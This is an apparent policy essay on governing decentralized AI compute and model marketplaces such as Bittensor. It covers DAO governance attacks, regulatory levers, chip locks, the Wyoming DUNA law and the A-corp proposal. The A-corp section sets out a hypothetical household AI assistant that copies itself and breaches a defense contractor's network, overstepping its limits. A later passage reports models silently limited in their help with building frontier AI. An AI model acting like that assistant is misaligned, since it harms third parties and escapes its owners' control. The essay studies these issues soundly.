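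Delays are much less useful when nobody is watching for bad proposals. Synthetify, an almost abandoned project, gave its members seven days to vote. In 2023 an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months, saw that nobody else voted, and then passed one that took the funds. Under Bittensor's planned reform, changes would take effect after a day or two unless enough reviewers objected, so it would also depend on reviewers paying attention.

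Someone who notices a bad proposal also needs a way to stop it. In November 2023, members of Indexed Finance, a small investment project, narrowly voted down an attempt to seize their treasury. Six days later, a second attacker arrived with more tokens. The members' best remaining defense was their own proposal, already under way, to send the treasury to a contract that nobody controlled, where no one could recover it. The attacker settled for about $10,000. The DAO then gave control to a multisig run by former contributors, much as Beanstalk had done.

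The clearest success has come from **emergency powers**. In November 2023, the keyholders of Aave's emergency controls paused the markets affected by a security flaw, and its token holders then decided how to reopen them. Compound had no such quick remedy in September 2021, when its voters approved an upgrade with an error that gave out tokens by mistake. The repair had to go through the same slow voting process and could not undo the payments already made.

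Madhwal and colleagues present these incidents as illustrations and make no claim about how often such controls work. The evidence could understate both the benefits and the abuses, because attacks that a veto or delay deterred may never become public, and a group with a veto can quietly discourage proposals it dislikes.

For AI safety, an elected council with the power to remove a model within hours would be the most practical of these arrangements. Its members could examine evidence too dangerous to show every voter, such as weapon instructions the model had produced. But a delegate with 42% of the votes would have a large say in who sits on the council, and might be earning money from the model.

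Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, tries to offset the voting power of wealthy token holders by adding a second chamber in which each citizen has one vote. Such a chamber could give people who own few tokens real influence over safety rules. But someone has to decide who qualifies as a citizen and stop people from registering more than once, and open networks are designed to do neither.

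## What could regulators use in place of a responsible operator?

Regulators can still act on the companies and people that a decentralized marketplace depends on. These include the exchanges that trade its token, the websites that connect it to customers, the owners of its processors, the sites that host its models and the holders of its keys. A company that runs one of the customer websites comes closest to an ordinary operator, because it can answer for the service and switch it off, though only for customers who use that site. Some lawmakers and scholars would instead create a legal entity to hold responsible, or write limits into the network's rules.

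### Exchanges and investment funds

Miners who want ordinary money have to sell their tokens, usually on an exchange. Exchanges in the United States and the EU must register or hold a license, and they must check customers' identities, so regulators can demand records from them and press them to stop trading a token. The damage to a network would depend on how much of its income comes from tokens. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, reports that Chutes, the Bittensor subnet that sells access to models, pays out 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earns from customers. If the value of those rewards fell by half, its miners would lose almost half their income.

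Bittensor as a whole seems less dependent. Wu puts its revenue at $43 million for the first quarter of 2026. The network issued about 324,000 TAO that quarter, worth roughly $90 million at the early-January price of about $280. These figures are hard to reconcile with the ratio for Chutes, and Wu does not explain what counts as revenue.

TAO's history suggests that the token could survive losing its biggest exchanges, though the loss would hurt. Fortune (2024) reported that Binance and Crypto.com first listed it in April 2024. Until then, people had obtained it through mining, smaller exchanges and private sales. But it had already reached its record price of $757 in March 2024, according to Weiss (2025), in *Billionaire Barry Silbert says he hasn’t been this excited about a crypto*. A few investment firms had bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth, and such buyers don't need a popular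 exchange.

Customers could also pay miners in stablecoins, which Wu describes as the main currency of AI agents on blockchains. That would involve another company, such as Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC and can freeze the coins at a given address.

Investment funds give regulators less leverage than exchanges do. Grayscale, a crypto investment company, runs a trust that holds TAO and sells shares in it, so people can invest through an ordinary brokerage account. On 9 January 2026 the trust held $10.1 million in assets, or about 36,000 TAO, which is about as much as the network issues in ten days.

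Grayscale applied on 30 December 2025 to turn its Bittensor trust into an exchange-traded fund (ETF) on NYSE Arca, and amended the application on 2 April 2026, according to TAO Daily's *Grayscale Files Amended S-1 for Bittensor Trust* (2026). Another amendment, on 23 October, gave no starting date, and TAO still had to meet NYSE Arca's eligibility criteria, according to EconoTimes' *Grayscale Amends Bittensor Trust Filing for Planned NYSE Arca Listing* (2026). The ETF apparently had not been listed by early December.

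A listing would matter to the network because of how ETFs create shares. When the shares cost more than the TAO behind them, large trading firms could deliver TAO or cash to the fund, receive new shares in blocks of 10,000, and sell them at a profit. On 23 October a share cost $5.92 and represented $4.85 of TAO:

10,000 × ($5.92 − $4.85) = $10,700 per block

Demand for the shares would thus create demand for TAO, which supports miners' pay. Refusing the listing would prevent that new demand but would not take away anything the network already has. The fund's managers and the two companies that would store its TAO are responsible for the fund, but they have no say over what any subnet's model does.

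Both routes are blunt. A trading ban aimed at one harmful subnet would hurt every TAO holder. It would also rest on financial law, under which these tokens are hard to classify. US regulators set out five categories of token in March 2026, and the EU classifies tokens by their economic substance, but TAO pays for services, rewards work and trades as an investment. Wu warns that regulators would have to keep checking which use predominates.

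### Front ends and resellers

The company behind a front end sells an AI service to the public, so consumer law applies to it as it does to any other seller. The AI Act's duties for providers of AI systems may also apply.

A cloud failure in October 2025 showed how much crypto users depend on such companies. Wu reports that an outage at Amazon's cloud business took down Coinbase, Robinhood and several other platforms within minutes, while neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum stopped during any cloud outage that year. An order to a few front ends would probably have a similar effect on an AI marketplace, cutting off most customers while the ledger kept running. Tornado Cash offers further evidence, since its use fell sharply after its websites closed.

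A front end can also take steps short of closing, such as dropping one model from its menu, adding a filter or banning a customer. Unlike the ledger, it usually handles the prompts, so it could look for misuse and report it. The main drawback is that a company that checks millions of private conversations builds up a record that both thieves and governments would want.

Users can get around a restricted front end by using another one, such as a copy of the site hosted abroad. When Uniswap's developers removed some tokens from their website in 2021, people could still trade those tokens through other sites, because the contracts had not changed. Few casual AI customers would take the trouble to find another site.

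### Processors and chips

Large concentrations of AI hardware are hard to hide. According to Wu, Bitcoin-mining companies have been leasing their sites to AI firms, in deals worth more than $70 billion, because a new grid connection takes three to five years to obtain. These companies are listed and publish their accounts, so an authority can ask them who is using a large site.

Smaller suppliers are harder to oversee. Wu reports that io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but only 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. Regulators who started from the register would waste at least 97% of their effort on machines that were absent or had never existed.

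In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models capable of aiding cyberattacks. Checks of this kind suit a customer who rents a whole cluster. They would work much less well against a run that many people share. Suppose a network wanted to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days:

10²⁶ ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

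That is about 165 times the speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B, so it would take around 2,800 contributors with eight chips each. Each would perform about 3.6 × 10²² operations, below even the EU's lower threshold of 10²³. The real number of contributors would be higher, because training becomes less efficient as more machines join, and each share might be smaller still. A supplier that looked only at its own customers' totals would see nothing unusual, so it would have to ask each customer whether the job was part of a joint run. Regulators might do better to watch for the run itself, because organizers have to advertise to recruit thousands of strangers.

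Regulators could also work through chip makers, which are further upstream and much fewer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but customers can get around a sales rule by renting the chips. A stronger control would be to build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a signed license from the manufacturer or a regulator. This would be closer to an off switch than any other option in this section, and it would work on machines whose owners are unknown.

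A lock that let regulators disable chips remotely would be dangerous, because whoever stole the signing key, or took control of the office that held it, could disable hospitals' and rivals' computers along with the target's. Chips already sold without the lock would keep working for years, and buyers could turn to manufacturers in countries that did not require it.

### Sites that host model weights

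A miner has to download an open-weight model from a host, most often Hugging Face. The host can remove files that break its rules, infringe copyright or violate a law, and it may know who uploaded them. It can also remove versions of a model retrained to be less safe.

Removing a model from public download can stop it from spreading only if it happens quickly. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, the predecessor of LLaMA-2. About a week later, somebody posted them for anyone to download, and Meta's takedown requests failed to stop the copies from spreading. Late removal still makes a model harder for newcomers to find, but it would achieve little against a marketplace, because one miner with a copy can pass it to the rest. Removal would also deprive researchers who study dangerous models of an easy source of them.

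A host has more power before it publishes an upload than afterward. It could hold the most capable uploads for a safety test, which would delay developers and might drive some of them to sites that don't require one.

### Keyholders and core developers

People who can change a network's rules are the nearest substitute for its management. On Bittensor, for example, two of three keyholders could cut off a subnet's supply of new TAO, the network's token. Courts can order such people to use their power, and prosecutors can charge them, as they charged the developers of Tornado Cash.

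As with the Tornado Cash ruling, the drawback is that keyholders gain a reason to throw away their keys. They could also hand them to people unknown to regulators.

| Route | Does it supply someone to hold responsible? | Does it supply a means of stopping the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchanges | Only for trading, though their records can identify miners | No, but a ban can reduce miners' income |
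| Investment funds | Only for the fund | No |
| Front ends and resellers | Yes, for the service they sell | Yes, for customers who rely on them |
| GPU suppliers and data centers | Sometimes, through customer records | Yes, for the machines they control |
| Chip makers | For the chips, not for their use | Only if the chips contain a lock |
| Sites that host weights | Sometimes the uploader | No, once others have copies |
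| Keyholders and developers | Yes, for the network's rules | Payments and sometimes the ledger, but not the models |

Regulators would achieve the most by combining these approaches. An order to front ends would remove casual customers, and an order to exchanges would make it harder for miners to support themselves with tokens while they looked for new customers.

### A legal entity for the network

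A person suing a DAO may have nobody to deliver court papers to. Hu and Rong mention that some courts have allowed people to serve papers on anonymous blockchain users by sending them an NFT, which delivers the papers but does not reveal who received them.

The *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) offers a more orthodox solution. It lets a group of at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose become a legal entity, usually called a DUNA, that can own property, sign contracts, sue, and be sued. A DUNA's rules can consist partly of smart contracts, and a court can order it to dissolve.

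The act's supporters mainly wanted to protect DAO members. If a DAO has no legal entity, a court might treat it as a general partnership, in which every partner is personally liable for the group's debts. P2P Foundation's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* quotes Miles Jennings and David Kerr, who argued that this "would be catastrophic for DAO members". Members of a DUNA are not liable for the association's contracts or wrongs merely because they are members, and a judgment against the association is not a judgment against them, but they remain liable for harm they personally cause.

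The act gives regulators a defendant, possibly one with a treasury, but it does not require a DUNA to have an administrator, appoint an agent to receive court papers or keep a list of its members. If nobody else can accept the papers, the plaintiff may serve them on any member, but must first find one. Without a member list, it is also hard to check whether a DUNA meets the minimum size. An association that falls below 100 members now normally becomes an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments* (2026).

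The act also lets an association declare its ledger "fully immutable". A court could then dissolve the association and seize its treasury without stopping the contracts. In Hu and Rong's terms, the act narrows the accountability gap but not the incapacitation gap.

An AI marketplace might not fit the DUNA form. A DUNA can pay reasonable compensation for services, which should cover miners and validators, but it cannot pay dividends. Token holders who stake tokens behind a validator and collect a share of its income would have to show that they were providing a service. The act is also voluntary, so a network could remain without an address by not signing up.

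The shield also removes a reason to vote for safety rules. Without it, a token holder could lose a house over the network's negligence, whereas a member of a DUNA can usually lose only the tokens. But unlimited liability would fall mostly on small holders who had used their real names, while large anonymous holders would escape it.

### The Algorithmic Corporation

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes giving each AI agent, or group of agents, its own legal entity. It describes a household whose AI assistant makes 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to use it.

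Investigators would ask which human is connected to an action (thin identity) and which AI agent took it (thick identity). Thick identity requires telling AI agents apart, so that a penalty falls on the agent whose behavior needs to change.

Their answer to both is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that identifiable humans own and AIs run. Each A-corp has a secure digital certificate, which the owners give to an AI manager. The manager can pass limited permissions to other agents, for example to sign contracts of a certain kind. An action without the certificate has no legal effect on the A-corp, so an agent that lacks it cannot spend the company's money.

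The certificate links the A-corp directly to its owners, which establishes thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop through self-interest. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. A manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose both, so it would choose its subordinates carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. The survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and would avoid causing harm because paying damages would reduce their resources.

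This reasoning is attractive for agents that operate in the ordinary economy, but it has two weaknesses here. The first is that the certificate marks transactions that need legal recognition, and an agent can do much harm without making one. The agent that joined the contractor's network needed a password but no valid contract. Investigators could trace it through an A-corp only if it had left other evidence, such as a certified payment for the computer it ran on.

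An agent on a crypto network can hold tokens with a key and rent processors from strangers, so it can own resources without an A-corp or a certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient and turn to legal mandates. A mandate would work only if exchanges, cloud companies and GPU owners refused to deal with uncertified agents, so the proposal depends on the same intermediaries that regulators could already approach.

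Hu and Rong accept that an A-corp would give regulators someone to deal with, but object that punishing its owners would not stop agents running in sealed hardware on rented machines. They fear the owners would become a "moral crumple zone", meaning people who take the blame for a machine they barely control. The objection is right about agents that keep their money outside the A-corp. But if the A-corp owned its agents' money and computers, a court could freeze both, and the agents would stop when they could not pay the next rent on their machines.

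### Limits in the protocol itself

Hu and Rong would put the limits in the network's protocol, the shared rules that decide which transactions are valid. They contrast a speed limit, which a driver can ignore, with a barrier between two lanes, which works whatever the driver intends. In the philosopher John Searle's terms, a speed limit is a regulative rule because it governs something people can already do. The rules of chess are constitutive because without them there is no such thing as a legal move. A protocol limit would also be constitutive, so a forbidden payment would fail.

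They give two draft standards for Ethereum as examples. ERC-8004 sets up public registries of agents' identities, reputations and test results. Other agents cannot find an unregistered agent through these registries, and it cannot build a reputation there. ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment in a smart contract until an evaluator confirms the work. An optional check can prevent the job from starting if an agent's reputation is too low. Neither standard requires anyone to know which human is behind an agent.

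These rules mostly protect the customer. If a customer orders instructions for an attack, an evaluator who checks only whether the order was fulfilled will approve the payment. Preventing harm to others would require an evaluator accountable to someone other than the customer and provider, and the protocol would have to stop those two from choosing one who favors them.

A marketplace could go further and set conditions for payment. Bittensor's chain, for example, could withhold new TAO from any subnet whose owner lacked a credential from an identity-checking firm, or whose miners could not prove that they were running a required filter. This would control only who got paid.

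Hu and Rong say that such limits must meet four conditions. Legitimacy means that the people who set them have proper authority to do so. Contestability means that others can challenge and change them. Transparency requires plain explanations of the choices behind the rules as well as public code. Non-domination means that nobody can use control of the system to exercise arbitrary power over others. The conditions are demanding, as a comparison of two ways to impose the same limit shows:

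| Condition | Bittensor's keyholders add the limit | Programmers put it in an immutable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Weak, because the foundation chose the keyholders | Weak, because the programmers chose themselves |
| Contestability | Possible, if two keyholders agree to a change | None after launch |
| Transparency | Public code, but two keyholders can sign without explaining why | Public code, perhaps without an explanation |
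| Non-domination | Poor, because two people can change the limit at will | Better afterward, but one early choice binds everyone |

Anyone who holds the key needed to correct a bad limit can also abuse that key. Destroying the key prevents the abuse but also leaves nobody able to correct a bad limit.

A legislature could supply the missing legitimacy by ordering the keyholders to add a limit, with a court to hear objections. Hu and Rong expect something like this, with policy moving "upstream" to the makers of sealed hardware, the communities behind major blockchains and the developers who maintain the software. They warn that these groups often have less democratic accountability than regulators do. But a legislature can give such an order only if there are identifiable keyholders to receive it. Protocol limits are therefore easiest to impose on a network like Bittensor, which already has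 people in charge, and hardest to impose on the fully decentralized systems that the proposal is meant for.

### What stops people from copying the network without the limits?

Hu and Rong acknowledge that agents may move to more permissive chains, and nothing in the software prevents this. They still think this problem is easier than finding anonymous users, because regulators would be dealing with fewer builders.

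The better reason for optimism is that a copy of a network starts without the original token's value. By Wu's figures, if the new token were worthless, a copy of Chutes would have to pay its miners from customer revenue equal to between 2.5% and 5% of the old rewards, and few would stay. As long as a network depends mainly on its subsidy, a limit on who receives that subsidy is hard to escape by moving to a copy.

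That hold weakens as the network succeeds, because if customers paid the whole cost, miners could take them to a copy of the network and lose much less. Limiting payments also would not stop a person from running a downloaded model at home.

### The case for having no choke point

Supporters of these networks would reject most of these measures, because they believe the lack of a central point of control prevents any company or government from taking the service away from its users. As evidence, Grayscale cited Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 after a US government order.

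Grayscale has a financial interest in that argument. It charges the trust's investors 2.5% a year, or about $250,000 on January's assets. The wider group has much more at stake. Barry Silbert's Digital Currency Group, which launched Grayscale, was among the large buyers of TAO, and Silbert started Yuma to build businesses on Bittensor.

People increasingly depend on AI to work, study and write software, and a few companies decide what it will do for them. Those companies will sometimes make mistakes or give in to pressure, and so will the governments above them. When that happens, everybody loses the service at once, and a court may take months to restore it. Users may not even be able to see the change. In *14 June 2026*, an independent analyst's newsletter, Evans (2026) noted that Anthropic had limited how well its new models helped with building frontier AI, and had stated in its release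 notes that users would not see when this happened. Evans pointed out that a developer might receive poor code without being told. A supply of AI that nobody controls would limit the damage from such decisions, and may be worth having even though some people would misuse it.

Wu also argues for wider access, because shortages of processors leave many researchers and institutions in developing countries without AI. He notes that most of the networks' machines are in rich countries and that slow connections reduce the benefit elsewhere.

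This is a serious argument, and the June order strengthens it, but the protection comes mainly from open weights. A university that has downloaded a model and owns a server can keep using the model whatever happens to TAO. A marketplace is valuable to people who have no server, but on Bittensor they would depend on three keyholders and a foundation that has already frozen the ledger once. The keyholders and the foundation owe customers less than a company with a contract does, and they are harder to sue.

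Having many ordinary suppliers would also provide most of the benefit. If 20 identifiable companies in several countries served the same open-weight models, no single order or mistake could cut everybody off, and each company could still ban a customer who was planning an attack. Courts could require the government to give reasons for its orders and to aim them at particular uses.

This alternative fails people whose government controls the courts and blocks foreign companies. An anonymous network may be the only option that works for a dissident there, and losing it would be a real drawback of everything proposed above. But the same anonymity helps a person planning an attack, and the victims never agreed to that risk. The risk is probably acceptable for models like Covenant-72B, which can do little that a search engine cannot, but it is much harder to defend for a model that could help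 one person kill thousands.
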